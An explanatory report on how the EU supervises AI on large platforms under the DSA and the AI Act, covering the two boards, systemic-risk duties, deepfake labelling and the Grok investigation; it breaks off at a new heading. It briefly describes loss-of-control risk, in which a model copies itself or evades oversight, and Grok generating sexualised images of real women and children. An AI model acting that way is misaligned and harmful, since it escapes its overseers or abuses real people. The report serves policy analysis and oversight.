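# The European Board for Digital Services and the AI Act: how the EU supervises AI on the largest platforms

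## The two laws and the bodies that apply them

Two laws govern generative AI on the largest online services in the European Union (EU). The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets duties for online intermediaries, which are services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines that carry or store what their users post. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets duties for those who provide or use AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Each law also created an advisory board of national authorities: the European Board for Digital Services (the Digital Services Board) and the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board). The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds most of the power to investigate and fine the largest online services. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules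 on general-purpose models.

The chatbot Grok is a good example of how the two laws meet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, and users of the social network X can ask it for answers and images without leaving the network. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the issue is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission also widened an investigation, opened in December 2023, into X's recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts a user sees.

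That investigation concerns X as a service. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require X to assess and reduce the risks to society that arise from its design, functioning and use, whether those risks come from a chatbot, an algorithm or users. The AI Act applies to the model and the chatbot. Grok runs on a general-purpose AI model, and the company that develops the model has duties as its provider, whether people reach it through X, a separate app or another firm's product. The chatbot is an AI system and is subject to separate rules, such as the labelling duties of Article 50. For AI systems, the Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it in a professional capacity. A social network with a built-in assistant may be either, depending on who built the assistant and whose name it carries.

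A single fake nude that Grok makes and a user posts on X can therefore raise questions about X's risk assessment, the chatbot's design and the model's testing.

### What each law regulates, and since when

The DSA gives every intermediary some basic duties and online platforms more. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. These services must assess their systemic risks every year, pay for an independent audit and open data to approved researchers. According to European Sources Online, the DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, the Commission adopted its first designations on 25 April 2023, and the law has applied to all intermediaries since 17 February 2024. Designated services had four months to comply, so the first of them came under the rules in the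 summer of 2023, months before other intermediaries.

The AI Act classifies AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from minimal risk up to nine prohibited practices. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and scoring credit. Legislators added the ninth prohibition in 2026. It takes effect that December and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Providers of general-purpose models, which have a separate chapter, must document each model, inform the companies that build on it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models have further safety duties under Article 55.

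These parts of the AI Act took effect in stages after the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first eight prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

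Because of the staggered dates, in January 2026 the Commission itself could have fined the company in the Grok case under the DSA but not under the AI Act.

### The Digital Services Board

The Digital Services Board consists of the Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities responsible for the DSA in each member state. Germany's coordinator is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, and Ireland's is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Article 62 of the DSA requires coordinators to send high-level officials. Each member state has one vote, and the Board decides by simple majority. The Commission chairs and convenes the Board, prepares its agenda, and provides administrative and analytical support, but has no vote.

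Article 61 describes the Board as an independent advisory group, but its independence is limited because it needs the European Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission's *European Board for Digital Services* page lists three aims for the Board: consistent application of the DSA, guidance and analysis on emerging issues, and help with supervising very large services.

Article 63 gives the Board tasks to meet these aims. The Board supports joint investigations by several national authorities and helps them analyse audit reports. It issues opinions and recommendations to the coordinators, and it can advise the Commission to open proceedings against a very large service. A coordinator may disregard the Board's opinion but must give reasons. The Board also publishes a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. The second report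 came out on 1 July 2026 (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

The Board has more influence in two situations. If at least three coordinators suspect that a provider based in another member state is breaking the law and harming users in their countries, the Board can ask that state's coordinator to look into it. In a crisis, such as a serious threat to public health or security, the Commission may order very large services to take special measures only if the Board has recommended it.

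The Board cannot open its own investigations, demand documents from a company or impose fines. The Commission holds those powers over very large services. Article 56 gives the Commission sole authority over the extra duties of these services, including those on systemic risk. It shares authority over their other duties with the coordinator of the country where the provider has its main establishment, and that coordinator can act only as long as the Commission has not opened proceedings on the same infringement. Fines can reach 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

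In practice, the Board mostly comments on cases that the Commission has built. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) reported on 15 April 2026 that it had given its views on the Commission's preliminary findings about TikTok and four pornographic platforms. According to AKOS (2026), the Slovenian coordinator, the Board backed the Grok investigation at its meeting of 4 February 2026, nine days after the Commission announced it.

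### The AI Board and the AI Office

Like the Digital Services Board, the AI Board cannot investigate or fine companies, but its membership is different. Each member state has one representative, with a three-year term that the state can renew once, according to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, which reproduces the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. These representatives are delegates of their governments, whereas the DSA requires its coordinators to act independently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer. So do the European Economic Area countries outside the EU, according to the Commission's page on the AI Board.

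One of the national representatives chairs the AI Board, and the members adopt its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that Ireland, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, chaired the meeting of 18 November 2026. At that meeting, the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect its chair for a two-year term.

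Under Article 66, the AI Board advises and assists the Commission and the member states. It helps coordinate national authorities, shares technical expertise and can issue recommendations and opinions on its own initiative. It also advises on enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. In August 2025, for example, the Board and the Commission confirmed that the code of practice for those models was an adequate way for providers to show compliance. A standing sub-group brings together the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems.

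The AI Office is an enforcement body within the European Commission and has no legal personality of its own. It has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. The office can evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their providers and ask for corrective action. These powers formally belong to the Commission, which delegates the work to the office but imposes any fine itself. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, extended the office's enforcement to certain AI systems.

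The AI Office is also the AI Board's secretariat. It attends the meetings without a vote, convenes them when the chair asks and prepares the agenda. It therefore both enforces the rules on models and organises the work of the body that advises on that enforcement. The Commission has a stronger position on the Digital Services Board, which it also chairs.

| | Digital Services Board | AI Board | AI Office |
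|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | DSA, Articles 61–63 | AI Act, Articles 65–66 | AI Act, Articles 64 and 88 |
| Members or staff | National Digital Services Coordinators | One representative per member state | Commission staff |
| Chair | Commission, without a vote | A member state's representative | None; part of the Commission |
| Secretariat | Commission | AI Office | None |
| Main work | Advice, recommendations, yearly risk report | Advice, recommendations, coordination of national authorities | Supervision of general-purpose models |
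| Power to investigate | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Power to fine | No | No | Through the Commission, since August 2026 |

In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three designs for EU-level governance: a unit inside the Commission, a separate EU agency, and a mix of the two. They preferred the mix as the most robust. They also expected AI Act enforcement to become entangled with DSA enforcement, and thought the AI Act's authorities might become the core of broader "digital agencies" with expertise in several laws. Little of this has happened so far at the level of the two boards.

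### Links between the two boards

Both laws allow their boards, in general terms, to cooperate with other EU bodies. Under Article 62 of the DSA, the Digital Services Board may invite observers and experts and may cooperate with other Union bodies and advisory groups, but it must publish the results of that cooperation. Article 66 of the AI Act allows the AI Board to cooperate, "as appropriate", with other Union bodies, expert groups and networks, and lists "digital and media services" among the relevant fields.

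Neither article names the other board. The DSA does not mention the AI Board because legislators adopted it in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. The AI Act could have named the Digital Services Board but does not, although it gives the European Data Protection Supervisor a permanent observer's seat. Under Article 65, the Digital Services Board could attend the AI Board's meetings only by invitation, case by case.

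The European Board for Digital Services has said it intends to cooperate with the AI Board. Its *Annual Work Plan* for the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026 sets six priorities. The three thematic priorities are the safety of minors, illegal products and content, and trust in the information space, and the plan does not mention AI under any of them. AI appears under the sixth priority, cooperation with other regulators, which lists the AI Board first among the bodies with which the Digital Services Board "aims to further engage and cooperate". The plan sets no date or joint task for this cooperation.

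The other mention is in an annex on the Board's eight working groups. Working Group 4, on the integrity of the information space, covers "recommender systems and AI as a risk factor", along with elections, disinformation and foreign interference. Working Group 1 covers how the DSA interacts with other laws, which would include the AI Act, though the annex does not single it out.

Since then AI has come up from time to time in the Board's work. The Grok case prompted its clearest statement on the subject, which called for coordinated action on new risks from AI chatbots and reminded platforms of their duties under the DSA, according to MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026). The April statement, mostly about minors and age verification, does not mention AI. The July risk report touches on AI. AKOS's *The Digital Services Committee has adopted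 its second annual report* (2026) mentions programmes that protect public figures from fraudsters who imitate them with generative AI. On 19 November 2026 the Board adopted its work plan for 2027, again with six priorities. The web summary by the European Board for Digital Services (2026) mentions neither AI nor the AI Board.

Neither these statements nor the Commission's pages about the two boards mention a joint meeting, shared working group or observer seat. The AI Board's account of its November 2026 meeting does not mention the Digital Services Board either, although that board met in the same city the next day. The two may still have had contact. The word "further" in the work plan suggests that they had, and officials can talk without announcing it. But the DSA requires the Digital Services Board to publish the results of its cooperation with other bodies, so any substantial joint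 work should appear in the public record.

Both boards have publicised joint work with other bodies. The Media Board (2026), which brings together Europe's media regulators, announced its first joint meeting with the Digital Services Board in July 2026, on minors and media freedom. The AI Board's sub-group on the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules wrote joint guidance with the coordination group for those devices. The European Commission lists no equivalent sub-group for the DSA.

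Deepfakes would have been an obvious subject for a shared group, since both laws deal with them. When the AI Board set up a sub-group on transparency in 2025, the AI Office asked member states for experts on Article 50 from "relevant Member States' ministries", according to the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025). A government whose ministry works closely with its Digital Services Coordinator could bring in DSA experience through these experts, but the request did not require it.

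For now, the most dependable link between the boards is the Commission. It chairs the European Board for Digital Services and runs the secretariat of the AI Board, and its Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology includes both the AI Office and the staff who enforce the DSA. The AI Office's page also associates the AI Board with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre that provides technical help with DSA cases, although Article 65 of the AI Act does not give the centre a seat on the board.

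## Systemic risk under both laws, 2024 to mid-2026

Both laws require companies to manage "systemic risk", but the term has a different meaning in each. In the DSA it covers risks to society that arise from a very large service. In the AI Act it covers risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that builds such a model into its own platform has duties under both laws. The AI Act addresses this overlap only in Recital 118 of its preamble.

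### The duties under each law

Article 34 of the DSA sorts the risks that the provider of a very large service must assess into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

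The provider must consider how its algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect these risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, with particular regard for freedom of expression. A provider might redesign a feature, adjust its recommender system or mark deepfakes.

A provider must assess the risks every year, and also before it launches any new function that is likely to have a critical impact on them. A chatbot built into a social network is an obvious candidate. The provider sends its risk assessments and Article 37 audit reports to the Commission and its national coordinator, and later publishes them. According to the European Board for Digital Services, the provider also has a month after receiving the audit to publish what it has done about the auditor's recommendations.

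Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model.

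Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Because the AI Act's threshold is based on computation and the DSA's on number of users, a powerful model with few users can come under the AI Act's safety duties, while a very popular service that runs on a small model may not.

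Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. Only some have a counterpart in the DSA:

| Duty under Article 55 of the AI Act | Nearest duty under the DSA |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Testing and adapting algorithms, one of the possible measures in Article 35 |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Articles 34 and 35 |
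| Document and report serious incidents | None; Article 18 covers only suspected crimes that threaten life or safety |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | None |

The DSA is stricter in one respect: Article 55 does not require a yearly independent audit.

### Recital 118 and its presumption

According to Recital 118 of the AI Act, an AI model or system embedded in a designated service is subject to the DSA's risk-management framework. The "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act "should" therefore "be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

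A recital explains the purpose of a law but does not bind anyone by itself. In its 1998 *Nilsson* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions. No article of the AI Act repeats the presumption. Article 55 contains a separate presumption for providers that comply with harmonised European standards, and it allows providers to rely on codes of practice until such standards exist. It does not give a DSA risk assessment the same status. The closest provision is Article 9(10), which allows providers of high-risk AI systems to combine their risk management with procedures under other EU laws, but it does not apply to general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also addresses the relationship between the two procedures, again in a recital (32).

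Recital 118 can still guide interpretation. A court could use it to find that a platform has met its duty to "assess and mitigate" a particular risk because its DSA assessment already dealt with that risk properly. The court would find it much harder to use the recital to excuse a company from reporting serious incidents or securing its model, since the DSA has no corresponding duties. Model evaluation falls between these cases. A platform may test its chatbot thoroughly for the DSA, but it would test the chatbot as users encounter it, with filters in place, and could miss what the underlying model can do without them.

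The exception in the recital is weak in practice because it applies only once someone has identified a risk the DSA does not cover, and the recital does not make clear who has to look for one. If the presumption also covers the duty to search for such risks, a provider has less reason to look for evidence that would end the presumption. The AI Office could find such risks in its own evaluations, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to them. But enforcement began only in August 2026, so no case had tested the presumption by mid-2026.

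### A platform that embeds its own frontier model

Suppose a social network with 60 million EU users trains a model above the compute threshold and builds it into its app as an assistant. Under the DSA, the company must assess the assistant before launch and include it in its yearly assessment and audit. Under the AI Act, the company is the model's provider and must meet the duties in Article 55. How much the presumption helps depends on the risk.

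**Election falsehoods.** If the assistant gives voters a wrong polling date, both laws may apply. Article 34 of the DSA covers negative effects on elections, and Recital 110 of the AI Act lists effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content among the systemic risks of models. The presumption is most plausible here because the harm depends largely on things a DSA assessment can examine, such as how the service presents answers, how many people see them and whether it directs users to official sources.

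**Harm to minors.** The DSA expressly covers this risk, through both the rights of the child and the protection of minors. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits less well. A small model can also encourage a teenager to self-harm, so the risk is not clearly "specific to" advanced capabilities. The presumption would hold, but it would make little difference if Article 55 required little on this risk.

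**Help with a biological weapon.** The DSA might apply on public security or public health grounds if a user obtained dangerous instructions from the assistant. But the main concern is whether the model gives people meaningful help that they could not get elsewhere. Specialists must test for that, and the danger continues if someone steals the model or uses it outside the platform. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists this risk, and the code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to assess it. The presumption probably fails, at least for the model's underlying capability.

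**Loss of control** is the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct, for example by copying itself or evading oversight. It may arise during development, before the model has any users, whereas the DSA assessment begins with a service. The AI Act covers this risk, but the DSA assessment provides almost no basis for the presumption.

The presumption helps even less if the company also sells the model to other businesses. Recital 118 applies only "to the extent" that a model is embedded in a designated service, so the company would still need to meet the full Article 55 obligations for its other customers.

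### Whether the two laws fit together

The Commission sees the laws as complementary. Article 91 of the DSA required it to review how the law interacts with other EU legislation by 17 November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the review, examined 54 laws. It found that 46 fully complement the DSA and that eight have at least one provision that may overlap with it. On systemic risk, the staff cited Recital 118 and Article 55 of the AI Act and restated the presumption as settled, without discussing its legal force. By contrast, they noted that the EU's political advertising law has a similar link to the DSA only in a recital.

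The argument for complementarity is that a platform should not have to assess the same danger twice for two sets of officials, and the DSA process already exists, covers the whole service and includes an outside audit. The European Commission's review, *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), names the AI Act as a source of overlap only for manipulative design, which several EU laws restrict. Respondents to the Commission's surveys, however, listed the AI Act among the laws that most often overlap with the DSA, and online services estimated that overlapping rules take up 15 to 30% of their internal legal and IT resources. This is the companies' own estimate and concerns EU law in general, so it does not measure the combined burden of the two duties on systemic risk.

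In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study commissioned by the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) considered the overlap in risk management "very narrow" but potentially significant where it occurs. They reasoned that a platform that only deploys another company's AI system does not have the provider's duties. Even a platform with its own AI would rarely fall under the rules for high-risk systems, which generally leave out search engines and online shopping. The overlap would therefore mainly concern platforms that also provide a model with systemic risk.

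The study describes this as uncommon too. It argues that Google is not automatically providing a general-purpose model when Google Search shows an answer written by Google's model Gemini, because Google is using the model itself. This reading is open to doubt because, under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a company that builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system on the market has also placed the model on the market. Google also sells access to Gemini separately. As more platforms add assistants that run on their own models, the overlap is likely to be wider than the study suggests.

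The study also misstates the recital, under which the presumption fails when risks not covered by the DSA emerge. The study's version refers instead to risks "not covered by AI Act". Read literally, that would remove the exception for biological weapons and loss of control, because the AI Act covers those risks.

Graux and colleagues also worried about gaps between the laws. The AI Act has no explicit duty to moderate what a model produces, and the DSA's moderation rules apply once a service hosts content. The company that generates an image and the company that hosts it may judge it differently, and different authorities supervise each. The study recommended guidance on when one risk assessment is enough for both laws, and a code of practice on illegal AI-generated content that covers both generation and moderation. It also called for close collaboration between the Digital Services Board,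 the national coordinators and the AI Act's authorities.

A more basic objection is that the DSA does not suit generated text. Legislators wrote it for intermediaries, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, and often only one person sees it. The objection matters less for an assistant inside a designated platform, because Article 34 covers the design and functioning of the service, including its algorithms. For a standalone chatbot, it may determine whether the DSA's heaviest duties apply.

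The European Commission replied to this objection in its November 2025 review. It wrote that AI services may count as online platforms or search engines, and would then have the strictest duties once they reached the DSA's user threshold. It designated ChatGPT nine months later. In the review, the Commission also cited the case of Zalando, an online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders. The EU's General Court upheld Zalando's designation as a very large platform in September 2025, which shows that a company cannot escape designation by mixing its own offering with that of third parties. But the court treated Zalando as a platform only "in so far as" other traders sell there, so one could still argue that purely generated answers are different. The Commission considered the DSA's definitions adequate for now but may revisit them in its next evaluation, due by November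 2027, partly because of generative AI.

On balance, the view that the two laws complement each other is convincing for risks that depend on how a service presents and spreads content, but weak for risks that lie in the model itself. The Commission does not separate these two kinds of risk in its review, but it sees scope for regulators to coordinate better, for instance through the European Board for Digital Services, so that companies are not punished twice for the same conduct.

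### Generative AI in the Digital Services Board's risk reports

The Board's yearly reports under Article 35(2) of the DSA give some evidence of which AI risks the DSA process identifies. The first came out on 18 November 2025, a day after the Commission's review. HAKOM, the Croatian regulator, listed the impact of generative AI among the report's key findings, along with mental health, minors and intellectual property. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a paper on social media, compared the report with two rounds of the platforms' own assessments and found shortcomings in how the report identified risks and countermeasures.

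The European Board for Digital Services based its second report, dated 1 July 2026, on the published risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, research and submissions from civil society. The report covers 17 February 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Board treats AI as a "risk factor" that makes other risks worse, much like recommender systems or advertising. AI appears in this role under most of the report's headings, including child abuse material, fraud and public health. The report does not mention the AI Act.

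Its section on elections describes a risk similar to the first one in the example above. Civil society groups told the Board that chatbots can spread falsehoods and be manipulated by outsiders. One of these groups, Democracy Reporting International, found that several chatbots answered ordinary questions with wrong or invented information about candidates, procedures and who may vote. None of the chatbots consistently referred users to official sources. The quoted passage does not name the chatbots, so some may have been standalone products not yet designated under the DSA.

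There is more evidence on minors and gender-based violence. The Board reports that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, have spread widely on some services. Platforms acknowledged that generative AI makes realistic abusive images easier to produce, and Instagram listed "nudification" tools, which undress people in photos, as an emerging trend. Save the Children Denmark warned that platforms now include AI tools by default, so children encounter them without looking for them. Google also assessed the risk that generative AI could give text instructions for abusing or grooming children. The DSA process can therefore identify the risk that a model's answers help someone cause harm, at least when the harm belongs to a category that platforms already monitor.

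Biological weapons and loss of control do not appear in the report. The section on public security covers terrorism, unrest and panic during disasters, and its example of an AI risk is fake content meant to stir up violence. This is only indirect support for the view that the presumption should not extend to biological weapons or loss of control, because the Board summarised the "most prominent and recurrent" risks, and a platform may have assessed a rarer one that the summary left out.

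Some social media companies reported countermeasures such as blocking harmful requests to chatbots, labelling AI content and "red teaming" their AI systems, which means simulating attacks to find weaknesses. Red teaming resembles the adversarial testing in Article 55, so the two laws may have more in common in practice than their wording suggests. Search engine providers reported letting people request the removal of sexual deepfakes from results, and limiting visual search to stop it from matching private individuals' faces. The Board names AI-generated summaries as a feature relevant to elections and public debate, but its section on search engines lists no measure aimed specifically at these summaries.

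The Board cautions in both editions that it did not single out any measure as a best practice, even though Article 35(2) calls for best practices, and that it did not assess whether any company had complied with the law. A measure may be common because it is cheap, and a company that reports a measure may not apply it effectively. The second report also leaves out measures that companies took to comply with other EU laws. These could include work done for the AI Act, so the Board's silence on the Act does not show that platforms ignored it.

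The underlying assessments also have problems. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD found no substantive change in how platforms treated risks to elections and public debate in their November 2025 reports. If a platform's assessment is poor, a presumption based on it would carry its faults over to the AI Act.

On 28 May 2026, the Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision under the DSA's risk assessment rules, finding that the marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its platform. The European Board for Digital Services expects such decisions to inform future editions of its report. The report's outlook chapter does not mention AI.

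## Labelling deepfakes, 2022 to December 2026

The DSA dealt with deepfakes before the AI Act did. Under Article 35(1)(k), adopted in 2022, a very large service may need to reduce its systemic risks by prominently marking images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The service should also give users an easy way to flag such content. The provision covers content faked by any method, including photos edited by hand.

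Marking deepfakes is only one of the possible measures listed, and a service can argue that others work better. The Commission could fine a service for reducing its risks poorly overall, but is unlikely to fine it for a single unlabelled deepfake.

In March 2024, before that year's European Parliament elections, the Commission issued guidelines under the DSA on election risks. It advised services that let users create synthetic media to make that media detectable, for example with watermarks or metadata (information about a file's origin stored in the file). It also advised services that spread such media to label it clearly and give users tools to label their own posts. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission expects a service that does not follow them to show that its own measures work equally well.

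A platform has to recognise a deepfake before it can label it, but it often receives only a file with no sign of its origin. Legislators wrote the AI Act's transparency rules partly to solve this problem. Recitals 120 and 136 describe the duties to make AI output detectable as "particularly relevant" to the DSA, especially to very large services' duty to address risks to elections and public debate.

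### Marking by providers, labelling by deployers

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the provider of a system that generates or manipulates images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its artificial origin. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the input largely unchanged.

Under Article 50(4), the deployer must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. The disclosure must be clear and made by the time someone first sees or hears the deepfake. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer may make the disclosure in a way that does not spoil the work. AI-generated text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility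 for it. Neither duty applies to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to introduce machine-readable marking. Deployers got no extension and have had to label deepfakes since August, although *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents 2 December as the end of a transition for labelling in general. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

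### One fake video, from generator to platform

Suppose that, three days before a national election, someone makes a video in which a candidate appears to admit taking bribes.

A company that offers an AI video generator in the EU must mark the videos it produces, wherever the company is based. The mark may not last. Filming the screen removes the metadata, as does the compression many platforms apply to uploads, and heavy editing can damage a watermark in the picture. Someone making a deepfake can also avoid the mark by downloading an open model and running it with their own software. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 of the AI Act covers open-source AI systems but not a model or component that is not a system in itself. The Commission only encourages the developers of such models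 to build marking in.

If a campaign agency makes a deepfake video, the agency is a deployer under the AI Act and must label it. The party that ordered the video is not a deployer if it left the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. If a private supporter makes the same video at home, nobody has to label it. The European Commission lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media among its examples of personal use outside the Act. The test is whether the activity is professional or brings in money regularly, so a supporter whose video reaches millions of voters may have no duty to label it, while an influencer with a small paying audience does. A supporter who acts on behalf of a party that is a deployer also falls under the party's duty. People who only repost the video are not deployers, because they have not used the AI system.

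The generator's provider must mark the file even when the user is a private person. In the supporter's case, that mark may be the only sign of the video's origin that reaches the platform.

Hosting a deepfake video does not in itself make a platform a deployer under the AI Act. Article 35 of the DSA requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections, and marking deepfakes is one way to do so. Smaller platforms do not have this duty. Like all hosts, they must deal with notices about illegal content, but a false video about a candidate is not illegal in every member state.

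| Who handles the video | Duty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that offers the generator | Machine-readable mark (AI Act, Article 50(2)) | National market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the AI Office |
| Campaign agency | Visible label (AI Act, Article 50(4)) | National market surveillance authority |
| Private supporter | None under the AI Act | Police or courts, if the video breaks another law |
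| Very large platform | Reasonable measures against election risks, which may include marking (DSA, Article 35) | Commission |
| Smaller platform | Process notices of illegal content (DSA, Article 16) | Digital Services Coordinator where the platform is established |

The gap is widest when a private person posts a lawful but deceptive video on a smaller platform and the file has lost its mark. In that case, nobody has a duty to tell viewers the video is fake. A very large platform may also miss such a video, but the Commission can at least ask how the platform looks for deepfakes.

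### The code of practice and the guidelines

Article 50 does not prescribe a marking technique, but a voluntary code of practice provides the detail. Independent experts wrote the code in two working groups, one on providers and one on deployers, and the AI Office facilitated the process. According to the European Commission, the participants included AI companies, developers of marking techniques, civil society groups and academics.

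Member states commented on drafts of the code through the AI Board, and the working groups' chairs presented the second draft at the Board's meeting of 20 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* dates the final version to 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board have both found the code adequate for showing compliance. The Commission's account of the drafting does not mention the Digital Services Board, although some of its members supervise the smaller platforms where unlabelled deepfakes may end up.

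Under the code, providers should mark output in several layers, so that one mark may survive if another is lost, and deployers should label deepfakes and certain texts. Deployers may use free EU icons, one for fully AI-generated content and another for human work that AI has altered.

The Commission promises signatories legal certainty, but legislators wrote in recital 41 of the 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. The advantage of signing is mostly practical. A signatory can point to the measures in the code, whereas a company that chooses its own measures must show that they are adequate, and market surveillance authorities in different countries may judge them differently.

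By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, with 56 signing both. Signatories must accept all the commitments in a section they sign. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed as providers, so the code covers several of the most widely used generators. Those that signed as deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, advertising agencies and news sites. The signatures are a poor guide to how many deceptive deepfakes will be labelled, because people who want to deceive voters have no reason to sign.

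The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, after a public consultation and input from member states in the AI Board. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help users detect AI content, but confirmed that platforms that only host content are not liable under the AI Act. The code has no section for platforms as hosts. Meta, for example, signed as a provider of AI, and its commitments do not cover every deepfake that users upload to Instagram.

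Any binding duty on a platform to label other people's deepfakes must therefore come from the DSA. The new marks may make that duty more demanding. In 2022 a very large service could say it had no reliable way to recognise synthetic video. If most major generators mark their output, a service will find it harder to defend a system that deletes or ignores those marks.

### The Grok case

X has offered Grok inside its service since 2024 and also uses it to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked the chatbot to alter photos of real people, and it produced images of women and children undressed and in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the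 Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

Labels would have done little for the victims, because anyone who saw Grok reply to a photo with an altered version knew that an AI had made it. The image and its spread harmed the victims whether or not viewers thought it was real.

Under Recital 136 of the AI Act, a label should not affect whether content is illegal, and a host must process notices about labelled content like any others. In its guidelines, the Commission cited Recital 137 to make a similar point, that a provider or deployer does not make its system or the output lawful just by complying with Article 50. A platform that knows of an abuse image must therefore act on it, even if the image is correctly labelled.

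According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the Commission's investigation rests on X's duties to manage risk under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's measures to protect minors mostly concerned their age and access to the platform, and such measures don't protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

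Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok even if X argues that it is a separate product, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Her article is an opinion piece that summarises a forthcoming study, but the wording of Article 34 supports her, since it expressly covers a service's "related systems". If the reports do leave Grok out, the Commission may find it easier to prove that omission than to prove that particular filters are inadequate.

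On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the investigation as open, and there were no reports of preliminary findings, the stage at which the Commission sets out its objections and the company can reply. The investigation was ten months old, which is not long for a DSA case. On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. Some of the advertisements used AI to impersonate public figures. The examples of possible remedies in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) include verifying advertisers, training reviewers and sharing warnings with banks, but not labelling deepfakes.

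The Commission consults the Digital Services Board after issuing preliminary findings, as it is now doing in the Meta case. In the Grok case, the Board is known only to have supported the investigation in February 2026 and called for coordinated action on chatbots.

### The ban on intimate deepfakes and child abuse material

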